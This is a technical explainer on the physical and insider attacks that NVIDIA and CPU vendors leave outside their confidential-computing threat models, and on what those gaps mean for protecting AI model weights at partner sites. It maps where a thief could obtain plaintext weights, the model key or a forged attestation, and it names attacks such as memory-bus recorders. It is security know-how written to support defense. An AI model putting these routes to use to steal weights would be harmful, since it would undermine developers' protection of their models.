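# Which physical and insider attackers accelerator TEEs leave out of scope, and what that means for model weights at partner sites

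## What an accelerator TEE does and what the security levels demand

Developers of large AI models often run them on computers owned by others, such as cloud companies, governments or customers with their own data centers. By November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and ran its models on three makes of accelerator chip, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by the newsletter writer elsiejang1. At such partner sites, other people control the building, the servers and the management software. To run a model there, the developer has to load its weights, the numbers produced by training that hold the model's abilities. The developer's security lead must first judge whether the site's protection is good enough for that model.

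The judgment matters because a copy of the weights is very nearly a copy of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US research organization RAND in 2024, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and doesn't need the data or research behind the model. To run the model, the thief needs its architecture, which may be deducible from the structure of the weights, and some computing power, which RAND then priced at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to the stolen copy.

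A trusted execution environment (TEE) in an AI accelerator (a GPU or similar chip that does the heavy arithmetic) is a set of hardware and firmware features that keep the machine operator's software from reading or changing what the chip processes. NVIDIA, which markets this as confidential computing, introduced it with its Hopper generation of GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists it for the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. elsiejang1 notes that Google's TPUs did not yet support it.

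### Why the weights have to be decrypted

The weights of a model with, for example, 2 trillion parameters stored in 4 bits each fill 1 terabyte. The developer can encrypt them on disk and on the network with ordinary tools, so that anyone who copies the file can't use it without the key.

A GPU can't run a model on encrypted weights. To produce each token of an answer, it multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, layer after layer. Encryption replaces the weights with bits that look random, so multiplying by them would produce noise. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, points out that code and data must therefore sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the model runs. Security engineers call this data in use, as distinct from data at rest or in transit, and the TEE is designed to protect it.

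### One inference in confidential mode

NVIDIA's GPU TEE requires a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the operator of the host computer. AMD and Intel both sell server CPUs that can create CVMs. The CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data when the CVM writes it to memory and decrypts it when the CVM reads it, so an administrator who dumps the server's memory gets ciphertext.

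The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. On reset, the GPU checks its own firmware, starting from its root of trust, the component that all later checks rely on and that is not itself checked. Here, the root of trust consists of unchangeable startup code and a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. The startup code verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece of firmware then verifies the next. If a host administrator tries to install altered firmware, the GPU will not run it without a valid signature.

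In this mode the GPU also blocks most of the access a host normally uses to manage it. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100, the main Hopper GPU, by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the window through which the host sees the chip's control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to do so.

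Next the CVM boots, and the NVIDIA driver inside it opens a session with the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices. The design assumes that an attacker can listen to this connection, so the driver and GPU carry out a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each sends the other a value computed from a private random number, and both can then calculate a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot. They derive the working keys from that secret (44 on an H100), with separate keys for commands, error messages and each direction of data transfer.

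A shared secret is worth little if the device at the other end is a fake, or a real GPU with its protections off. Attestation deals with this. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware and settings, which a remote party checks before releasing keys or data. On an NVIDIA GPU it works as follows:

1. The GPU combines its burned-in secret with measurements of its firmware (cryptographic hashes, which change if the firmware changes) to derive an attestation key.
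2. It signs a report with that key. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and configuration.
3. A verifier program in the CVM follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a doctored driver cannot substitute another.
4. The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.
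5. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and programs can run on it.

The CPU can issue a comparable report about the CVM. A careful developer keeps the key to the weights on its own server, away from the partner site, and sends it only after checking both reports. The attestation key is therefore as valuable to a thief as the weights, because anyone who holds it can vouch for an unprotected machine, and the developer's server will then send the key to the weights.

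The CVM then decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again under a session key and places them in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all access. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, decrypts it and writes the plain weights into a protected region of GPU memory. The cipher, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, also attaches a tag to each message that exposes any alteration. Both ends count messages, so an attacker cannot record a message and resend it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster alternative for Blackwell, in which a compatible CPU and GPU encrypt the PCIe link in hardware and need no buffer.

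From then on, the weights stay in place, and only prompts and answers travel. A prompt enters by the same encrypted route, the GPU computes on unencrypted weights and text, and the answer leaves encrypted. The firewall blocks the host from reading the protected region, and the copy engines encrypt anything they move out of it. When the CVM shuts down, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before another customer can use it.

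Gu and colleagues intercepted traffic on the encrypted route between driver and GPU on an H100 and found that the contents of commands were encrypted but much of the metadata was not. A hostile host could follow which operations were under way and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Transfer times also gave hints about transfer sizes. None of this exposes the weights. They could not determine whether the same applies to the path used by CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which nearly all AI programs use the GPU, because NVIDIA keeps that code closed.

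No single GPU can hold the example model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the eight that one CVM can control have 640 in total, which is too little. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes according to NVIDIA, so four would be enough, and a full rack of 72 has 20.7 terabytes. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Hopper GPUs send that traffic unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs in one CVM, and NVIDIA has announced confidential computing across a whole rack for the Rubin generation, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

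### Why the GPU's memory is not encrypted

The CPU encrypts a CVM's memory, but the GPU does not encrypt its own because manufacturers build the two differently.

Server memory comes in modules that plug into sockets on a circuit board. A technician can pull a module out, or fit a device between it and the socket. A modern accelerator instead uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor dies inside the same sealed package. The wiring between the HBM and the processor never comes out to a connector, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap it.

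NVIDIA's threat model excludes opening the GPU package and probing the HBM because such attacks are considered highly impractical, so the GPU protects this memory with access control alone (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). About 90% of the memory can belong to the protected region. A later paper by Gu and colleagues attributes the difficulty to the package's many layers, dense connections and protective coatings, and adds that an attempt to get in has a high chance of destroying the silicon. Their own experiments all went through software and the PCIe interface, so they are relaying an engineering judgment that they did not test.

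HBM's speed also makes encryption harder. A Rubin GPU reads its HBM at 19.2 terabytes per second. With the example model spread over four GPUs, each holds 250 gigabytes and can read its whole share in about 13 milliseconds, which it does repeatedly while generating text. An encryption circuit would have to keep up with every read, and it would take up chip area, use power and add delay. CPUs can encrypt their memory, but they move far less data per second.

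The weights are encrypted on disk, on the network and across PCIe, so an attacker who captures them there still needs a key. In HBM they are unencrypted and protected by access control, which stops requests that arrive through the chip's normal interfaces. An attacker who could read the memory by another route would get the weights without needing a key.

### Three insiders

At a partner site, "insiders" are people with privileged access in at least three different jobs, and the TEE's protection against them differs by job.

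A system administrator has software access, with control of the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines) and usually the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard for remote maintenance. The administrator can reset a GPU, load new firmware onto it or assign it to another virtual machine. NVIDIA designed the TEE to stop this attacker. Signed firmware, attestation, the firewall and memory wiping each counter one of those powers, and Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the GPU blocks access to tenant data through maintenance and debugging routes. The administrator can still switch the machine off. The remaining risk is a flaw in the TEE, whether on the CPU or the GPU. The CVM holds the session keys and handles the weights before the GPU gets them, so an attacker who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's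 protection. Gu and colleagues list flaws that researchers have recently found in both AMD's and Intel's CVMs.

A technician can open the case, swap parts and attach equipment, and the TEE protects only partially against this. A recorder on the PCIe connection captures ciphertext, and NVIDIA counts such basic physical attacks as in scope but excludes "sophisticated" ones. How much a technician could do depends on where NVIDIA draws the line between the two, what time and tools the technician has, and whether anyone is watching.

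An employee of the chip vendor could defeat attestation without ever visiting the site. NVIDIA provisions the identity of every GPU, signs the firmware, owns the root certificate and runs the services that publish reference measurements and revocations, so every check in the attestation procedure depends on trusting NVIDIA. If an employee could get malicious firmware signed and listed among the approved versions, a GPU running it would pass attestation, and neither the developer nor the site's operator would have any cryptographic means of noticing. The same risk applies to staff at the CPU's maker, whose attestation is used to verify the CVM. Nothing in these papers suggests that this has happened, but customers cannot remove the risk through configuration, because the TEE shifts the need for trust from the site's operator to the vendors.

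### The five security levels

Whether these gaps should stop a deployment depends on who is likely to exploit them. The usual yardstick for this is RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources. Each security level describes a system that can withstand the class with the same number. The figures below come from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND that reprints the definitions unchanged.

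| Level | Attacker the system should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or untargeted attempts | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | Up to $1 million |
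| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND assumes that an SL5 attacker has ten times the staff and a hundred times the money of an SL4 attacker. About 1,000 people work for years on one target with up to $1 billion. Their expertise is years ahead of anything public, in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hacking, and they can draw on infrastructure and access that their state has built over decades. Even the most powerful states run only a handful of such operations, whereas the leading countries can each mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year. RAND is accordingly more cautious about SL5 defenses. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their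 attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

The budgets cover the specific operation and exclude what the attacker already owns. RAND warns that a state that has developed a technique once can use it again at a small fraction of the original cost, so the budget for an attack can overstate how far it deters such a state. RAND also assumes in most of its analysis that a foreign state is stealing in secret. Protecting weights is significantly harder than the levels imply where a country's own intelligence services use state power against organizations on their soil, which matters a good deal to a developer choosing between partner sites in different countries.

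SL3 covers insiders, by which RAND mainly means staff of the organization that holds the weights, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher. RAND also counts on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model, among the settings that need protection. The people with access in that setting work for the partner, and the developer has usually neither hired nor vetted them. A technician acting alone fits SL3 reasonably well, but one paid by an intelligence service is part of an SL4 or SL5 operation.

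A security level applies to a whole system, not to a single chip. Each level adds measures to those of the level below, and strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so even a perfect TEE would not protect a second, less secure copy of the weights elsewhere. RAND first lists confidential computing at SL4, as one of dozens of measures. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use. They agreed much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker.

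RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed purpose-built facilities for running models at that level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data-center operators and government specialists, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), keeps RAND's assumed attacker, with 1,000 people and $1 billion, and measures current accelerators against it. It finds that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation falls short because its memory isolation still depends on a TEE in the CPU and the commercial threat model excludes physical attacks.

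## Reading what vendors include and exclude

A vendor's scope statement lists the attacks the vendor aims to resist and the ones it does not. A security lead has to read NVIDIA's closely because its threat model includes some physical attacks and excludes others. In the August 2025 white paper on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Nertney and Mandakolathur include software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback (reinstalling an older, flawed version), cryptographic attacks, and the rollback or replay of data. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

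Denial of service matters little when the worry is theft. An operator who cuts the power to a GPU gets no weights, because the GPU loses its keys. The two physical categories matter much more, and the white paper defines neither. The closest it comes is a goal, stated two pages earlier, that interposers on buses "such as PCIe and DDR memory" must not leak data or code. An interposer is a device placed between a processor and another part to record or alter the signals, and DDR is the ordinary memory that plugs into a server's motherboard. Recording PCIe traffic is therefore a basic attack, and using an electron microscope presumably is not. The white paper doesn't classify much of what a well-equipped technician might try between those two, such as measuring a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage so that it makes errors.

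The document also ends with a notice that it is for information only and is not a warranty. So even for an in-scope attack, the customer has a design goal, not a contractual commitment. A developer who wants recourse if a PCIe tap succeeds will have to negotiate it with the seller.

### How the Consortium defines the two phrases

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVIDIA's goals as aligned with the charter of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body at the Linux Foundation whose members include the large hardware and software vendors. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes both kinds of physical attack:

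- Basic attacks include removing memory chips while they are cold enough to keep their contents, monitoring buses and caches, and plugging an attack device into an existing port such as PCIe or USB-C. The Consortium counts these as in scope.
- Sophisticated attacks "typically require long-term and/or invasive access to hardware". The examples are scraping away layers of a chip and probing it with an electron microscope. The Consortium counts these as out of scope.

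By this wording, opening a GPU package to reach its HBM counts as sophisticated because it is invasive. A recorder that a technician leaves on a bus for six months is harder to classify, because bus monitoring is in scope but attacks that need long-term access are not. The Consortium offers its text as a description, not a formal definition, and accepts that some vendors include grey areas that others exclude. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not adopt the wording for NVIDIA, so a developer can use it to frame questions to the company but cannot assume it describes NVIDIA's position.

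The Consortium excludes most hardware supply-chain attacks. It keeps only "gross" changes in scope, such as an added debugging port. It leaves out attacks on the components that provide the TEE, including those carried out while a factory makes the chip or generates its keys. NVIDIA's two lists contain no supply-chain attacks. Elsewhere in the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur tell buyers that vendors provide ways to detect whether anyone meaningfully modified the hardware in transit. The methods they then describe check a chip's identity and firmware, so they would miss an alteration that left both intact.

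Measuring a chip from outside is another uncertain case. The Consortium warns that a TEE's assurance assumes there are no exploitable side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing or power use. In its example, an attacker with physical access records a processor's power use during a calculation with a secret key. If a 1 in the key takes more work than a 0, the recording reveals the key bit by bit. The Consortium says TEE vendors, other suppliers and application developers share responsibility for preventing this. NVIDIA's treatment of side channels covers remote management, the debugging port and performance counters, all of which the GPU restricts or disables in confidential mode. It does not cover power measurement.

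The Consortium also aims only to make theft by a platform's owner or operator no longer "economically or logically viable", which is less than the word "confidential" suggests. It adds that nation states and some academic institutions weigh this differently. Nation states are the attackers in RAND's SL4 and SL5. Economic viability also depends on the value of what is stolen, so a tap that isn't worth building to read one company's payroll could be well worth building to steal a frontier model.

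### CPU memory belongs to Intel and AMD

NVIDIA aims to stop DDR interposers, but in the servers its white paper covers, this depends on hardware that NVIDIA does not make. The CVM's memory sits in DDR modules attached to an Intel or AMD processor, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the memory's protection comes from "facilities provided by the CPU vendors".

*Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes how memory protection works on Intel processors. The memory controller encrypts data with AES-XTS. Some chips also offer an integrity mode, which attaches a short tag to each line of memory so that the processor can detect whether someone has altered or moved the data. The tags take up space that would otherwise hold error-correction codes, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. They also don't protect against a device that only records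 data.

A recording of encrypted memory can still be useful to a thief. AES-XTS varies the ciphertext by memory address but not by write, so writing the same value twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can guess some of the values can build a dictionary that maps ciphertext to plaintext. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe repeated ciphertext on PCIe as "unacceptable" for much the same reason. The GPU avoids it by changing an input to the cipher with every message, but the CPU's memory in the same server has no such protection.

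Intel and AMD both decline to cover TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in October 2025 and that used a recorder on DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the work does not change the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD told the researchers that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason, according to The Hacker News (2025). Four weeks earlier, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) took the same position on a different attack that needed access to the motherboard. (SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for CVMs, and Intel's is called TDX.) SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that their attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that attestation uses the CVM as its trust anchor.

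The Consortium treats bus monitoring as a basic attack, and NVIDIA lists DDR interposers among the things it aims to stop, but the two companies whose processors would have to stop these attacks put them out of scope. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper would reasonably conclude that the memory bus is protected. To avoid this mistake, the reader has to identify which company's chip must provide each promised protection, then check that company's exclusions.

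*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (June 2025) lists Intel's and AMD's exclusions as side channels, memory integrity and sophisticated physical attacks, such as microscope probing and fault injection. A reader of that summary would not expect "sophisticated" attacks to include the use of a memory recorder.

A vendor may fix a flaw even when the attack is outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and is out of scope, but AMD still supplies firmware fixes, with releases dated December 2025. "Out of scope" means that the vendor has not promised a fix, but a developer should still require the fixed firmware when one exists.

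### NVLink, generation by generation

NVIDIA's statements about NVLink have changed with the hardware. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, called taps on "PCIe or NVLink connections" the easiest attack to picture, and responded that NVIDIA encrypts every path into and out of the GPU. The 2025 white paper repeats the passage but mentions only PCIe. It says elsewhere that when eight Hopper GPUs work together, the NVLink traffic between them "remains unencrypted".

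The 2025 text still includes a general statement that anything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. That cannot be true of Hopper's multi-GPU mode, for which the mode's own description is more reliable. The mode, which NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, protects data on the PCIe link but not on NVLink. All eight GPUs in the server belong to a single CVM, so no other customer's software shares the NVLink connections, but someone who tapped the wiring would see the data.

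Blackwell closes this gap by encrypting NVLink. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists the HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers as supporting this encryption. In the same post, NVIDIA reports that turning on confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5% on a B300 server running a 397-billion-parameter model, so operators have little performance reason to leave it off. In October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to its 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

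VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA "encrypts every bus" across the 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVLink connections in the full Rubin rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. This would be a real advance on Hopper, but it is unclear whether the rack also encrypts HBM, because "every bus" may or may not include the wiring between HBM and the processor. NVIDIA claims on its product page to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean either encryption or the kind of access control that guards Hopper's unencrypted HBM.

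NVIDIA's more general claim to encrypt models "in use" is no better evidence that Rubin encrypts its HBM, because the company makes that claim for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin together, and Hopper's HBM holds plaintext. A developer should assume that Rubin's does too unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise in writing.

### The exclusions in one table

The table sorts eight attacks by how NVIDIA's 2025 white paper treats them, and includes later information where the text above gives it. "Delegated" means NVIDIA relies on another company for the defense. "Unmentioned" means the attack is in neither of NVIDIA's lists and no stated goal clearly covers it.

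| Attack | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator reads memory or loads altered firmware | Defended | In scope as a software attack |
| Tap on PCIe | Defended | The CVM and GPU encrypt the traffic, and NVIDIA names this attack in its goals |
| Tap on CPU memory | Delegated | NVIDIA names it in its goals but relies on Intel and AMD, which both exclude it |
| Tap on NVLink | Hopper: unmentioned; Blackwell: defended | Hopper sends the traffic unencrypted; Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs in a CVM; NVIDIA advertises rack-wide protection for Rubin |
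| Opened GPU package | Excluded | Invasive, so sophisticated by the Consortium's description |
| Power measurement near the chip | Unmentioned | The Consortium assumes that no exploitable side channel exists |
| Altered part | Unmentioned | The GPU rejects unsigned firmware; the Consortium includes only "gross" hardware changes |
| Insider at the chip vendor | Unmentioned | The Consortium excludes attacks during chip manufacture and key generation |

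An attack that the vendor doesn't mention can be more troublesome than one it excludes. The developer at least knows to find another defense against an excluded attack, but may assume that the chip handles an unmentioned one while the vendor assumes that the site does. Until the vendor says whether the chip covers an unmentioned attack, it is safest to plan as if it were excluded.

NVIDIA has described one precaution against its own insiders. Nertney wrote in 2023 that the company destroys all other copies of an H100's burned-in key during manufacture. If so, an employee could not later copy the keys of working GPUs out of a database. Customers cannot check this claim, and the precaution would not hinder an employee who could get malicious firmware signed.

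### Other makers' accelerators

None of these statements applies to another company's chips. elsiejang1 points out that one weakly protected chip or building is enough to expose the weights. This matters to a developer such as Anthropic, which uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia.

TPUs have no confidential computing, according to elsiejang1, so there are no exclusions for a customer to read. Google offers it on rented machines that contain NVIDIA GPUs, and Sina reports that the company is extending it to its A4X Max machines, which use NVIDIA's GB300 racks. A partner who advertises confidential computing on Google Cloud could therefore have it on a GPU machine but not on the TPUs in the same building.

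AMD's SEV-SNP bulletins concern its server CPUs, so they don't cover Instinct, its line of AI accelerators. The VentureBeat article *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* reports that NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component of its racks, whereas AMD's Helios rack prioritizes open standards. This comparison is about design priorities and doesn't establish what an Instinct chip protects. Before loading weights onto Instinct or Trainium, a developer needs to learn from the maker whether the chip keeps the host out of its memory, whether it can produce an attestation report, which links it encrypts, and which physical attacks the maker excludes.

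### What "protected from the infrastructure owner" means

NVIDIA's marketing addresses this security lead's worry, but in broader terms than the white paper. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* identifies theft of the weights by the infrastructure owner as the biggest risk for model providers. It proposes Confidential Containers, which run packaged applications inside small CVMs, so that model providers do not have to trust the operating system and hypervisor on the owner's host. The article does not discuss the owner's physical access to the building or the technicians the owner employs. Its list of what the design does not protect covers application flaws, loss of service, software-only isolation, and network and storage security. The list omits physical attacks, so a reader who takes it as complete will conclude that the hardware resists them.

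NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* promises model owners that their weights are protected on infrastructure they do not own, and data owners that their data is never exposed to the operator or "any privileged insider". It lists no physical attacks as out of scope.

In October 2026 NVIDIA added a product aimed at frontier developers, called Confidential Bare Metal. The developer gets a whole server at someone else's site and runs its own software on it, without the site operator's hypervisor. Sina lists hardware isolation, attestation and access control as the protections, and names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the cloud companies that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA's product page describes the arrangement as "keeping the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary".

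To a security engineer, that last phrase has a narrow meaning. The trusted boundary contains the parts that have to behave correctly for the protection to work. A provider outside it can run malicious software without defeating the protection, as long as the protection covers that attack, but the provider may still be able to get in by another route. When a TEE is said to protect against the infrastructure owner, "owner" means someone acting through software or a basic physical attack. A reader without this background may wrongly conclude that the weights are safe from a partner who owns the infrastructure, when that partner could do more than these attacks.

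The Consortium's own text makes the mistake easy. The Consortium defines a TEE as an environment where unauthorized parties cannot view the data, and lists the infrastructure owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" as possible unauthorized parties, but it gives the exclusions several pages later. Other organizations repeat the claim without the exclusions. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes TDX as protecting virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks". That sentence has no qualification, although Intel excludes memory interposers. Hydra Host, a company that rents out GPU servers, promises that not even the facility operator can access what is inside.

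*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 *Ars Technica* article, examined such claims and found that none of the chipmakers made the exclusions prominent. It also identified more than a dozen other organizations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false. A security specialist with over three decades of experience said it was surprising to see Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The article says some TEE users, including Meta, add their own protections.

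Attestation does not correct the misreading, because an attestation report does not cover what someone has connected to the board. Hydra Host offers customers cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine, the firmware is intact and the protections are on, but all three can be true of a server with a recorder attached to its memory.

Some descriptions are more careful. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure an entire system, and advises users to include the remaining risks in their threat model. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor is an architect at NVIDIA, acknowledges that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and depends on the data center's physical security. At a partner site, the partner normally provides that security. A developer that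 chose a TEE because it did not trust the partner still relies on the partner's locks, guards and technicians, unless it negotiates its own controls.

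## Tracing where weights and keys can be reached

A vendor's exclusions apply to a product, so a security lead also needs an exposure map that shows where an attacker at a particular site could get the weights. To make one, the lead follows the weights from the encrypted file on the partner's storage to the failed GPUs that leave the building, then follows the keys, which take a different route. At each place, the lead notes whether the data is plaintext or encrypted, who can touch it, and what a successful attacker would gain.

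There are three prizes to look for:

- A fragment of the weights in plaintext, such as the share in one GPU's memory.
- The model key, which decrypts the whole file. With 256-bit AES it is 32 bytes long, short enough to copy by hand.
- A false attestation, which lets an unprotected machine pass the developer's checks, so that the developer's own server sends it the model key.

The model key is useless without the encrypted file, but the partner stores that file, so the developer should assume an attacker has it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, also assumes that the attacker controls the site's storage and network. Changing a stolen model key doesn't protect the file the attacker already has, because the old key still opens it. A false attestation does more lasting damage. When the developer changes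 the key or sends a newer model, the attacker can request the new key in the same way, until the developer stops accepting that machine's reports.

The table maps a site that uses NVIDIA's GPU TEE.

| Place | State of the data | Who can reach it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's storage | Encrypted | Storage and backup administrators | The encrypted file |
| Key service | Keys in plaintext inside the service | Whoever runs it or can edit its rules | The model key |
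| CPU and its memory | Plaintext in the processor, encrypted in the memory modules | Technicians; anyone who breaks into the CVM | Potentially any of the three prizes |
| PCIe and the bounce buffer | Encrypted | Technicians and host administrators | Ciphertext, timing and some metadata |
| GPU package | Plaintext in HBM | Someone able to open the package | A fragment |
| NVLink | Plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | Technicians | On Hopper, intermediate results and any weights that GPUs copy to each other |
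| Network between servers | Depends on the developer's software | Network administrators and technicians | Whatever the software sends unencrypted |
| Failed and retired parts | HBM loses its contents without power; identity keys remain | Repair staff, shippers, recyclers | Possibly the means to make a false attestation |

### From storage to the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that theft of the encrypted file still matters, because a thief can keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Plaintext weights can also end up on disk, because some inference programs convert the weights into a format that suits the GPU and save the result, and a crash can write the contents of memory to a file. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* states that any component that can access plaintext weights must be inside the boundary that attestation covers. The lead should therefore check every file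 the inference software writes, as well as the one the developer uploaded.

The CVM receives the model key and decrypts the weights, so for a time the CPU handles both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design where only the accelerator can obtain the key and the CPU just forwards ciphertext. NVIDIA's GPUs don't work that way because, as Intel notes in its attestation service documentation, the GPU's TEE relies on the CPU's to establish trust in the GPU. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection, as the TEE.fail researchers did with a memory recorder, could therefore gain any of the three prizes.

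Data on its way to the GPU passes through the bounce buffer as ciphertext, which an administrator can copy without touching any hardware. Blackwell's hardware link encryption would remove the buffer, but Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 590 still listed only the buffer method for Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for link encryption in February 2026. The lead should ask which method the site's software uses.

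### What researchers found around the encrypted data

The main independent evidence on this route comes from two studies of the H100, which one team at IBM Research and Ohio State University published in 2025 and 2026. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it".

The 2026 study divides the traffic between the CVM and the GPU into six routes. On the route for driver commands, it found the readable metadata and the possible reordering described earlier. It also found weaknesses on these routes:

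- Memory management: the host can see and alter some of the queues that tell the GPU which commands to run next. An attacker might redirect the GPU to other commands, but the GPU checks signatures and should reject any that the driver did not sign.
- Memory wiping: the host can read the wipe commands but can't change them without detection. The signals that report a finished wipe have no protection, so an attacker could tamper with them.
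- Error reports: the host can see when the GPU logs a new memory error, though not what the error was. Gu and colleagues rate this as low risk because such errors are rare.
- Small transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor: Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 of them and found that those of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

The wiping result is the most relevant to theft, because if a wipe failed, the GPU's next user could get leftover weights. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate such a theft, and a GPU reset also wipes the memory before the host can access it.

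Metadata and timing can reveal information even when the contents are secret. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which other researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching memory and PCIe traffic. Encryption makes this harder, and none of the newer studies recovers weights from what remains visible.

The weights travel by the sixth route, CUDA, which Gu and colleagues could not inspect because its code is closed-source. They did see CUDA fetch keys for the GPU's copy engines. This is consistent with encrypted transfers and supports NVIDIA's account of how the weights reach the GPU, but doesn't confirm it. Their tests used a single GPU in each CVM, so they don't cover the links between GPUs or a whole rack.

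### Links, networks and discarded parts

NVLink can carry model weights as well as intermediate results, for example when software loads the weights onto one GPU and copies them to others. Technicians have ordinary reasons to handle NVLink equipment. For example, NVIDIA's datasheet for the Vera Rubin NVL72 lists switch trays that staff can swap while the rack keeps running.

Traffic may also cross the site's wider network, depending on the hardware. The example model fits in one Rubin rack, but on H100s it needs two eight-GPU servers, which exchange intermediate results for every token. NVIDIA's design for Confidential Containers leaves applications to set up their own secure channels. If the developer's software sends weights from one server to another in plaintext to save time at startup, the GPU's TEE does not hide them.

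HBM loses its contents without power, so a failed GPU that has spent a week in a crate holds no weights. If the operator instead moves a GPU to another virtual machine without cutting the power, protecting the weights depends on wiping its memory.

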